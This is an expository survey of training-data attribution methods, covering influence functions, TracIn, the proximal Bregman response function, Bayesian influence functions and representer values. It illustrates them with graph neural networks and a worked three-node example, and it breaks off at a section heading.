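# Influence functions and representer-style attribution for graph neural networks

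## Graph models and the different questions called influence

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and edges that link some of them. The network computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with its neighbours' vectors. People who train GNNs often want to know how much a result depends on one piece of the data, and they usually call this "influence". But researchers use the word for several quantities. Some mean the change that would follow if a node or an edge had been missing from the training data. Others mean the share of one prediction attributed to one training example, or how strongly one node's features affect another node's vector. These quantities can differ even for the same node in the same graph.

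"Graph" here means the input data, such as a citation network, a molecule or a social network. The "attribution graphs" in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) are a separate subject. They are diagrams of a language model's internal computation, in which the nodes are mostly features active inside the model and the edges are the linear effects of one node on another.

### Message passing

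Cora, a standard test dataset, is a network of 2,708 documents joined by 5,429 citation links. Each document has a 1,433-entry feature vector that records which words occur in it, and each belongs to one of seven classes. In node classification, the labels of some nodes are known and the task is to predict the rest.

Classifying each document from its own words and ignoring the links loses a lot of useful information. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares ordinary networks with graph convolutional networks of the same depth. The ordinary network reached 53% accuracy with one layer and 56% with two, while the graph networks reached 71% and 80%.

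Graph networks add message passing, the step in which each node combines its neighbours' vectors with its own. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. In each round, a message function computes a vector for every neighbour of a node, using the current vectors at both ends of the edge and any features of the edge. The node adds up these messages, and an update function turns the sum and the node's old vector into a new one. Gilmer and colleagues wanted one prediction per molecule, so they added a "readout" function that merges all the final node vectors. Node classification doesn't need a readout because each node's prediction comes from its own final vector, the node representation.

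The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is a simple case. Each of its layers averages every node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU). For all nodes at once, layer $k$ computes

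$$H^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(S H^{(k-1)} \Theta^{(k)}\right), \qquad S = \tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The rows of $H^{(k)}$ are the node vectors after $k$ layers, $H^{(0)}$ holds the input features, and $\Theta^{(k)}$ is the weight matrix. The matrix $\tilde A$ has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a self-loop that makes every node its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of neighbours, including itself. The two factors of $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ give a neighbour less weight if it has many links. Each layer carries information one edge further, so a node's representation after $k$ layers depends on everything within $k$ edges of it, a region called its receptive field.

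Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that the averaging did most of the work and the nonlinearities between layers very little. They took the nonlinearities out. The weight matrices then multiply together into a single matrix $\Theta$, and the whole network shrinks to

$$\hat Y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(S^K X \Theta\right),$$

where $X$ is the feature matrix, $K$ is the number of averaging rounds and softmax turns scores into class probabilities. This is simple graph convolution (SGC). The product $S^K X$ contains nothing to learn, so one can compute it once, before training. What remains is logistic regression on averaged features. On citation and social networks Wu and colleagues found accuracy comparable to that of the GCN, at a much lower training cost.

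For the study of influence, SGC's speed matters less than the convexity of its training problem. SGC trains a logistic regression, which has exactly one best solution when large weights are penalized, so "the model trained without this node" is well defined. A GCN with its nonlinearities intact is not guaranteed to have a single best solution, and two training runs on identical data can produce different weights. Much of the theory of influence on graphs therefore starts from SGC.

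### Training on a few labels

To train an SGC model is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss plus a penalty. In the notation of Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, this is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{v \in V_{\text{train}}} \ell(z_v, y_v) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta\|^2 .$$

Here $z_v$ is the averaged feature vector of node $v$, $y_v$ is its label, and $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The last term is the regulariser, which pulls the parameters towards zero, more strongly for larger $\lambda$.

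The sum runs over only the $N$ labelled training nodes, but each $z_v$ also depends on the features of neighbouring nodes, labelled or not. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labels per class, which is 140 of the 2,708 documents in Cora and 60 of the 19,717 in Pubmed, a larger citation network. They used the feature vectors of all the documents, however. In this transductive setting, training uses some of a graph's labels but has access to the features and edges of all nodes, including test nodes.

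An unlabelled node can therefore change what the model learns. Chi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation*, explain how. A labelled node supervises training directly through its label, and its features also contribute to the representations of other labelled nodes nearby. An unlabelled node contributes only indirectly, through its features, but it does so for every labelled node whose receptive field contains it. This indirect contribution is not negligible. Antonelli and Bojchevski (2025), in *Node-Level Data Valuation on Graphs*, estimated the value of every node in several networks and found that most of the top nodes were training nodes, but some unlabelled nodes ranked above many of the training nodes.

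### A three-node example

A very small graph is enough to show all of this by hand. It has three nodes in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, and each node has a single number as its feature:

$$x_1 = 4, \qquad x_2 = 0, \qquad x_3 = 2.$$

The model does one round of averaging with self-loops. Node 1 averages itself and node 2, node 2 averages all three nodes, and node 3 averages itself and node 2:

$$z_1 = \frac{4+0}{2} = 2, \qquad z_2 = \frac{4+0+2}{3} = 2, \qquad z_3 = \frac{0+2}{2} = 1.$$

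This plain average differs slightly from the GCN's weighting. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022) make the same choice in *Certified Graph Unlearning* because it simplifies the analysis, and report that accuracy stays competitive. Using the GCN's weights here would change only $z_2$, from 2 to about 2.45.

Node 1 has the label +1 and node 3 the label −1. Node 2 has no label, and it is the test node. The model has one parameter and predicts $f(v) = \theta z_v$, with a positive value counting as a vote for the class +1. Training minimises half the summed squared error plus half of $\theta^2$, so $\lambda = 1$ (the loss is a sum here, without the factor $1/N$):

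$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12 (2\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 (\theta + 1)^2 + \tfrac12 \theta^2 .$$

The derivative is

$$L'(\theta) = 2(2\theta - 1) + (\theta + 1) + \theta = 6\theta - 1,$$

which is zero at $\theta = 1/6$. The second derivative is 6 everywhere, so the curve is a parabola that opens upwards and this is its only minimum. The prediction at the test node is

$$f(2) = \tfrac16 \cdot 2 = \tfrac13 .$$

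The model fits poorly, predicting 1/3 at node 1, where the label is 1, and 1/6 at node 3, where the label is −1. Both labelled nodes have positive averaged features, so no single $\theta$ can give their predictions opposite signs. The fitted $\theta$ is positive because node 1 has the larger averaged feature, which gives its label more weight in the fit.

The unlabelled node, node 2, also affects $\theta$. Its feature of 0 halves the average at each of its neighbours. Without node 2, nodes 1 and 3 would have kept their own features, 4 and 2, and the same calculation with the same labels would have given $\theta = 2/21$, a little over half of the actual value.

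### What "removing a node" can mean

In a dataset of separate examples, removing one deletes its term from the loss and leaves the other examples and the test inputs unchanged. In a graph, a deletion also affects what remains, which Chen and colleagues call a "knock-on effect". Removing an edge stops every message that would have crossed it, which changes the nearby representations and the optimum that training finds.

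A node also plays three parts at once. It may supply a label, it supplies features that its neighbours average, and its edges give messages a path between other nodes. One can take away the label alone, the label together with the features, or the whole node with its edges. For node 1 of the example, the three removals look like this:

| What goes | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
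| Node 1's label | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Its label and its feature (set to 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The whole node, with edge 1–2 | – | 1 | 1 |

All three removals leave the same training problem, a single loss term for node 3 with $z_3 = 1$, because node 3 is two edges from node 1 and does not average over node 1's feature. They would therefore produce the same retrained $\theta$. But the test node's representation is 2, 2/3 or 1, depending on the removal, and the prediction scales with it. The last two rows differ because deleting node 1 also leaves node 2 with fewer nodes to average over, so node 3's feature has a weight of 1/2 in $z_2$ instead of 1/3.

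Papers differ in what they remove from the graph. Chien and colleagues were motivated by privacy law, under which a person may demand that a company erase their data from a trained model. They consider three kinds of request: erasing a node's features and label but keeping its edges, erasing one edge, and erasing a node entirely. *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (2025) has a similar list, but its feature deletion does not mention the label. Antonelli and Bojchevski delete whole nodes and leave removing only a node's label to future work.

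After retraining without a node, researchers must also decide whether to put the node back when the model makes its predictions, a choice that doesn't arise with ordinary datasets. Antonelli and Bojchevski measure both versions. With the node restored, the result captures only its effect on learning; otherwise, it also includes the loss of the node's messages at prediction time. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, build the same point into their notation for edge edits. They write the quantity of interest as $f(\theta, \mathcal{G})$ instead of the usual $f(\theta)$, a function of the parameters alone, because a change to the graph $\mathcal{G}$ can alter the result even if the parameters stay the same.

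### Three questions

Even with the meaning of "removal" settled, "How much does node 1 influence node 2?" could be any of these:

1. If the training data had lacked node 1, or only its label, and the model had gone through training again, what would $f(2)$ be instead of 1/3?
2. How much of the 1/3 comes from node 1's label, and how much from node 3's?
3. How much does the representation of node 2 depend on node 1's feature?

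Question 1 is about training influence, which is how a trained model changes when part of its training data is removed or altered. Retraining gives the reference answer. This is easy with three nodes but usually far too slow to repeat for every node of a large network, so influence functions estimate the answer from derivatives of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) still describes their purpose this way, but it also lists reasons to doubt retraining as the target: the outcome varies with chance, and removing examples one at a time can miss their combined effect.

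Question 2 keeps the trained model fixed and divides one of its predictions into shares, called representer values, which must add up to 1/3. If node 1's label were removed, training would produce a different $\theta$ and node 3's share would change too, so a share does not predict the effect of a removal.

Question 3 doesn't involve labels, except that they helped set the parameters, which now stay fixed. Nodes 1 and 3 are in the same position relative to node 2, so they have equal influence by this measure, even though their labels pull the prediction in opposite directions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced this feature influence in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* to find out how large a neighbourhood a representation actually draws on. They described it as related to the influence functions of statistics, which may be why the two share a name.

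Recent papers still use "influence" in different senses. *GNN-as-Judge* (2026), a method that has a language model label some of a graph's unlabelled nodes, uses "node influence" in the sense of question 3 to pick the nodes worth labelling. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a node's influence as the change in the already trained network's predictions when the node is removed from the graph. Deleting each node in turn and predicting again would be slow, so the method approximates this change from gradients, for all nodes in a single run of the network. Unlike question 1, this definition involves no retraining, so it measures only the effect of the missing messages. For node 1 of the example, this measure would leave $\theta$ at 1/6 and omit the label +1's effect on $\theta$.

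## Estimating the effect of removing a training example

Statisticians developed the influence function decades before anyone used it on neural networks as a cheap substitute for retraining.

### Origins in statistics

In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) measured how sensitive an estimate is to small disturbances in the data. He treated the estimator as a function of the data distribution and took its first derivative, which gives the rate at which the estimate moves as a little weight shifts onto a point $x$. For the mean, that rate is $x$ minus the mean, so a distant outlier can move the mean arbitrarily far, whereas the rate for the median is bounded.

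R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg worked on a related problem in regression: finding the data points whose deletion would change the fit most. Their 1980 paper used 24 data points and 10 parameters, few enough to compute the answers exactly. Researchers then tried to base such diagnostics on Hampel's curve, but Cook (1986) thought it "may be more of a hindrance than a help" here because it depends on the true underlying distribution. The version now common in machine learning avoids the true distribution and differentiates with respect to the weight of an actual training example.

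Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In one demonstration, they removed 20 of the 24 young children from a dataset of 20,000 patient records, then trained a model to predict hospital readmission. Three of the remaining four children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The learned weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the child indicator. But for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training set had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest.

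### The derivation

Let $R(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ be the average training loss, with any penalty on large parameters included, and let $\hat\theta$ minimise it. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0 .$$

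This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon)\right] \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0 .$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the bracket reduces to the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for the derivative gives the influence function:

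$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The last step is an extrapolation. It assumes that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate all the way to removal. For any quantity $q$ that depends on the parameters, such as a prediction or a test loss, the estimate is then

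$$q(\hat\theta_{-z}) - q(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n \nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Some papers report the effect of adding weight instead of removing it, which flips the sign.

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters. The gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at the optimum, and an example that the model fits badly tends to have a larger gradient. The inverse Hessian converts a gradient into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move further in directions that increase the loss on those points only slightly.

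### The estimate and the retrained answer on three nodes

In the three-node example the loss is a sum, so the factor $1/n$ drops out. The trained parameter is $\theta = 1/6$, the Hessian is the single number 6, and the prediction $f(2) = 2\theta$ has gradient 2. Suppose that node 1 loses its label but keeps its feature. Its loss term has gradient $2(2\theta - 1) = -4/3$, so the estimated change is

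$$\Delta f(2) \approx 2 \cdot \tfrac16 \cdot \left(-\tfrac43\right) = -\tfrac49 .$$

Retraining on node 3's label alone gives $\theta = -1/2$ and $f(2) = -1$, a change of $-4/3$. The estimate has the right sign but is a third of the right size. For node 3's label, the gradient is 7/6 and the estimate is 7/18. Retraining without that label gives $\theta = 2/5$ and a change of 7/15, so this estimate is only a sixth too small.

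To see why node 1 does so much worse, give its label a weight $w$ and solve for the best parameter:

$$\theta(w) = \frac{2w - 1}{4w + 2}.$$

The slope of this curve is 2/9 at full weight ($w = 1$) and 2 at $w = 0$, where it is nine times as steep. The influence function extrapolates in a straight line using the slope at $w = 1$, so it misses this change in slope.

The bend comes from the Hessian, which changes when a label is removed. Node 1 contributes 4 of the 6 units of curvature, and node 3 and the penalty contribute 1 each. Removing node 1's label leaves only 2 units, but the formula still divides by 6. An example's leverage $h$ is the share of the curvature that it contributes along its own direction, which is 2/3 for node 1 and 1/6 for node 3. Dividing each estimate by $1 - h$ corrects it exactly in this case, tripling node 1's estimate and multiplying node 3's by 6/5.

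*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this correction for general use. It amounts to a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed example and moves to the minimum of the resulting quadratic approximation. With squared error the loss is quadratic, so one step gives the same result as retraining. With logistic regression the correction is approximate but takes little extra computation, since $h$ requires only one more matrix-vector product. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from logistic regressions on image, audio and spam datasets. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled estimates were close to the retrained values. Strong regularisation removed most of the difference between the two methods because the penalty then supplies most of the curvature and no single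 example has much leverage.

The effect of removing several examples together is harder to estimate. When both labels are removed, $\theta$ falls to 0 and $f(2)$ changes by $-1/3$. The two plain estimates add up to $-1/18$, which is far too small a change, and the two rescaled ones to $-13/15$, which is far too large. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee relies on the assumption that different examples affect largely separate directions in parameter space. This is plausible with thousands of parameters but impossible with the single parameter here. A Newton step for the pair would be exact in this case, but each new set of examples requires its own inverse Hessian. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proposes a method that takes less computation, which also divides the rescaled estimate by the fraction of examples kept. In its experiments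 on synthetic and real data, this method and the Newton step were substantially more accurate than the plain and rescaled estimates, especially for larger removals.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, forming and inverting the $p \times p$ Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. But the formula uses the inverse only in a product with a vector, so Koh and Liang compute $s = H^{-1} \nabla q$ once for each test point and then take the dot product of $s$ with every training example's gradient.

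Computing $s$ relies on multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which software can do without forming the full matrix. For one example, this takes about as much computation as a gradient. The conjugate gradient method uses such products to solve $Hs = \nabla q$ step by step, but each step goes through the whole training set.

LiSSA needs only one example per step. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan designed it for training convex models, in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016). It rests on the matrix version of the geometric series, $H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$, which one can build up recursively from $s_0 = v$:

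$$s_j = v + (I - H)\, s_{j-1}.$$

The series converges only if the curvature is small enough. With $H = 6$ and $v = 1$, the recursion produces 1, −4, 21 and diverges. Dividing the loss by 10 leaves the best parameter unchanged and reduces the curvature to 0.6. The recursion then produces 1, 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 and converges to $1/0.6 \approx 1.667$. Dividing this limit by 10 gives $1/6$, the inverse of the original curvature.

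The saving comes from replacing $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly drawn example, which equals $H$ on average. For a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps, or 50,000 draws in total. The estimates still closely matched the results of retraining. Even a single run, though noisier, identified the most influential examples.

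### What goes wrong in deep networks

The derivation makes three assumptions. The loss must be strictly convex, so that the Hessian has an inverse and there is only one minimum. Training must have reached that minimum. The removal must be a small enough change for a linear approximation to be accurate. SGC with a penalty meets the first condition, and also the second if training converges, but deep networks usually violate both.

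The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity, $\lambda I$, to the Hessian to make it invertible. Koh and Liang tried this on a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But they retrained by continuing from the existing parameters, which gives changes that are easier to predict than those from training from scratch.

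Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks and got much less encouraging results. They started with networks for the small Iris flower dataset, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, and also retrained from the existing parameters. The rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and extra depth also hurt. These estimates used the exact Hessian, so a crude approximation of its inverse can't explain the failures. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the results of retraining were themselves noisy, so it was unclear what a good estimate should match. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence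 Functions*, still considered the cause of the fragility unclear.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are mostly accurate, but for a different quantity. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained parameters.
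2. Damping holds the parameters near their old values.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
5. Methods such as LiSSA solve for the inverse only approximately.

The last two are errors in the ordinary sense. The first three are differences between one question and another, and in the experiments of Bae and colleagues they accounted for most of the mismatch. Building those three into the target gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the parameters where training stopped, it is

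$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(\theta, x), t\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \|\theta - \theta^s\|^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new prediction exceeds its tangent line at the old one. For squared error it is half the squared distance between the two predictions. The model's own outputs in effect replace the training labels as targets, so $\theta^s$ is optimal by construction even if training stopped early. The second term subtracts the loss on the example with input $x$ and label $t$, so the new parameters no longer have to fit it. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ corresponds to removing the example. The third term is the damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.

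The PBRF is therefore the model that results from unlearning a single example while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The loss must be convex in the network's outputs but need not be convex in its parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that common losses such as cross-entropy meet this requirement.

In the three-node example, the PBRF coincides with retraining. With sums in place of averages, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, its minimum for node 1's label is at $\theta = -1/2$, the retrained value. The model is convex and fully trained, so the first three parts of the mismatch are zero, and the whole gap between −4/9 and −4/3 comes from the linear approximation. In large networks, the first three parts tend to matter more than the linear approximation, because the response to removing one example among thousands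 is nearly linear but the training problem has many minima.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several networks. These are the correlations between the influence estimates and three possible targets on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
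| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions is a small sample, and the rank correlations with the PBRF are lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet), but the contrast is still clear. Whether this makes influence functions useful depends on the purpose. The PBRF is enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples. But showing what a model would have been without a person's data requires the result of retraining, which these estimates don't provide for deep networks.

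*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target for language models. It replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the model's outputs.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores by deleting groups of sentences instead of single examples. They took every sentence with a chosen grammatical construction or fact out of a text corpus, then trained one language model with those sentences and one without, to confirm that the sentences caused the model's behaviour on that construction or fact. Then they checked whether influence scores would find the sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact, and results varied with the construction or fact chosen, the model's size and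 the approximation.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures an example's influence during the actual training run instead of estimating the effect of removing it. Each training step that uses example $z$ slightly changes the loss on a test example $z'$, and the influence of $z$ on $z'$ is the total reduction in that loss over all such steps. If each step uses one example, the influences of all training examples on $z'$ add up exactly to the fall in its loss between the start and end of training.

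Recording every step is impractical, so TracIn approximates twice. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. And a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, stand in for the full run:

$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } z' \;\approx\; \sum_{j} \eta_j \, \nabla L(z', \theta_j)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_j).$$

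Here $\theta_j$ is the parameter vector saved at checkpoint $j$, and $\eta_j$ is the step size in the stretch of training before it. The formula has no Hessian, and training need not have converged. A prediction can replace the test loss. In the three-node example, take checkpoints at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1/6$ with step size 0.1. Node 1's label raises $f(2)$ by 0.4 at the first checkpoint and 0.27 at the second, for a total of 0.67. Node 3's label lowers it by 0.2 and then 0.23, for a total of 0.43. Node 1's label has twice the effect of node 3's at the first checkpoint, but the two effects are nearly equal in size at the second.

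Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabeling 10% of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and ranking every image by its influence on itself. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and for representer points, which split a prediction into a share for each training example. All three methods used only the network's last layer here. TracIn also did better on MNIST, where it and influence functions both used all the parameters.

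TracIn differs most clearly from removal when the training set contains duplicates. If there are two copies of an image, deleting one may change almost nothing, so both get a removal score near zero even if together they matter a lot. TracIn gives credit to both. Its checkpoint version gives them equal scores, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, whereas tracing every step would score one copy higher because of the order in which training used them. Adding up individual scores over-counts near-duplicates, which is a drawback when someone wants a varied set of influential examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) avoids this by scoring a set as a whole, according to how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without it.

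### Bayesian influence functions and Traceprop

Two recent methods deal with the Hessian and with the cost of collecting gradients. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it. Parameters with a lower training loss are more probable, and an extra term keeps the cloud near the trained parameters $w^*$. The influence of example $i$ on a quantity $\phi$ is then

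$$\text{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w), \phi(w)\big).$$

If models that fit example $i$ better also tend to have a higher $\phi$, giving the example more weight would raise $\phi$. To estimate the covariance between the example's loss and $\phi$, one takes noisy gradient steps around $w^*$ and records both quantities along the way. This doesn't require inverting the Hessian, so it works even when the Hessian is singular.

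In the three-node example, treating the penalty as the prior gives a normal posterior with mean 1/6 and variance 1/6. The covariance formula gives +4/9 for adding weight to node 1's label and therefore −4/9 for removing it, which matches the classical estimate exactly. The Bayesian version avoids inverting the Hessian, but it is still a derivative, so extrapolating from it to a full removal produces the same leverage error.

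Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC, a leading approximation that builds the Hessian for each layer from two much smaller matrices. They used the linear datamodeling score, which correlates a method's predicted losses with the actual losses of models retrained on many random subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10, the two methods scored about the same, with the Bayesian method slightly ahead on smaller datasets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest language models tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so accuracy could not be checked in the same way. In a retraining test on a language model with 14 million parameters, EK-FAC did better.

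*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) uses the gradients that training already computes and normally discards. Most attribution tools make another pass over the data to recompute them, and sometimes a further pass to estimate curvature. Traceprop collects the gradients and estimates the curvature during training. In each tracked layer, it captures the inputs and the output gradients, whose products make up each example's gradient. It compresses both with small random matrices before multiplying them, so it never stores the full gradient in memory. From the same compressed pieces, it accumulates two small matrices per layer that approximate the curvature.

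In fine-tuning runs on a language model with 1 billion parameters, Traceprop added 2.6% to training time, against 10.7% for the best single-pass setting of LogIX, an existing tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. Attribution quality was nearly equal, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.641 and 0.639, but this was measured on a transformer small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Nautiyal also reports that on a 160-million-parameter model, noise obscured the differences between all the methods, and that gradient attribution found mislabelled examples and planted backdoors no better than gradient size or representation similarity did. This second result weakens the case for using mislabelled data to test influence methods, including in the test that favoured TracIn.

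### What each method costs

In this table $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ the number of parameters.

| Method | One-off preparation | Cost per query | Storage | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One training run per removal | One prediction per retrained model | Retrained models or their predictions | Training code and data |
| Influence function with LiSSA | None | Thousands of Hessian-vector products, then $n$ gradients | A few vectors of length $p$ | Final parameters and data |
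| EK-FAC | A pass over sample data, plus work that grows with the cube of layer width | $n$ gradients, unless stored | Two square matrices per layer | Final parameters and data; linear and convolutional layers only |
| TracIn | $n$ gradients at each checkpoint, if stored | One gradient per checkpoint, then $n$ dot products | Checkpoints, and optionally compressed gradients | Checkpoints, step sizes and data |
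| Bayesian influence function | None | Loss of every training and query example at every draw, shared by queries run together | One loss per example per draw | Final parameters and data |
| Traceprop | 2.6% to 11.3% of fine-tuning time in the tests above | One gradient, then $n$ short dot products | One compressed gradient per example | The training run itself |

Much of the recent engineering shifts computation from query time to a preparation step. A training example's gradient at a fixed model doesn't depend on the query, so *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) stores compressed gradients and reuses them. Other methods simplify the calculation. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces harmful answers back to fine-tuning data, uses no Hessian and only the last checkpoint, and scores examples by the angle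 between gradients. Pruthi and colleagues warned that TracIn scores from the final model alone can be noisy, because gradients are tiny once training has converged. Using the angle removes the effect of the gradients' size but leaves the noise in their direction.

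## Splitting a prediction into contributions from training examples

A representer value is the share of a prediction attributed to one training example. Representer values come from kernel methods, where they are based on the representer theorem.

### The classical representer theorem

A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product of their feature vectors. This similarity can be easy to compute even when the feature vectors have infinitely many entries. Every kernel defines a space of functions, built from weighted sums of similarities to arbitrary inputs, and a norm $\|f\|$ that measures the size of a function $f$ in that space.

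Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, considered training problems of the form

$$\min_f \; c\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big) + g(\|f\|).$$

The cost $c$ can be any measure of fit to the labels, as long as it depends on $f$ only through its values at the $n$ training inputs. The penalty $g$ must be strictly increasing. Every minimiser then has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i \, k(x_i, x).$$

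The best function uses only similarities to the training inputs, even though the search includes functions built from similarities to any inputs. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved this in 1971 for squared error with a squared-norm penalty.

To prove this, we split $f$ into a weighted sum of the functions $k(x_i, \cdot)$ and a remainder $v$ that is orthogonal to all of them. In this space, the value of a function at $x_i$ equals its inner product with $k(x_i, \cdot)$, so $v$ is zero at every training input and doesn't affect the training loss. By Pythagoras's theorem, any nonzero $v$ increases the norm of $f$ and therefore the penalty, so a minimiser must have $v = 0$.

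Most users of the theorem value it for replacing a search through an infinite-dimensional space with a search for $n$ numbers, which is how the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it. It is useful for attribution because each term in the sum belongs to one training example. The review *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that many of the weights are zero with suitable losses. In a support vector machine, the examples with nonzero weights are the "support vectors".

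Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a kernel that is fixed before training, but a network learns its features as it trains. The theorem also describes minimisers, and training a deep network rarely finds a global minimum. At best it reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *A representer theorem for deep neural networks* (2018) dealt with this by connecting deep networks to splines, which are functions pieced together from simple segments. Applying the idea to the last layer alone is much simpler.

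### The theorem for a network's last layer

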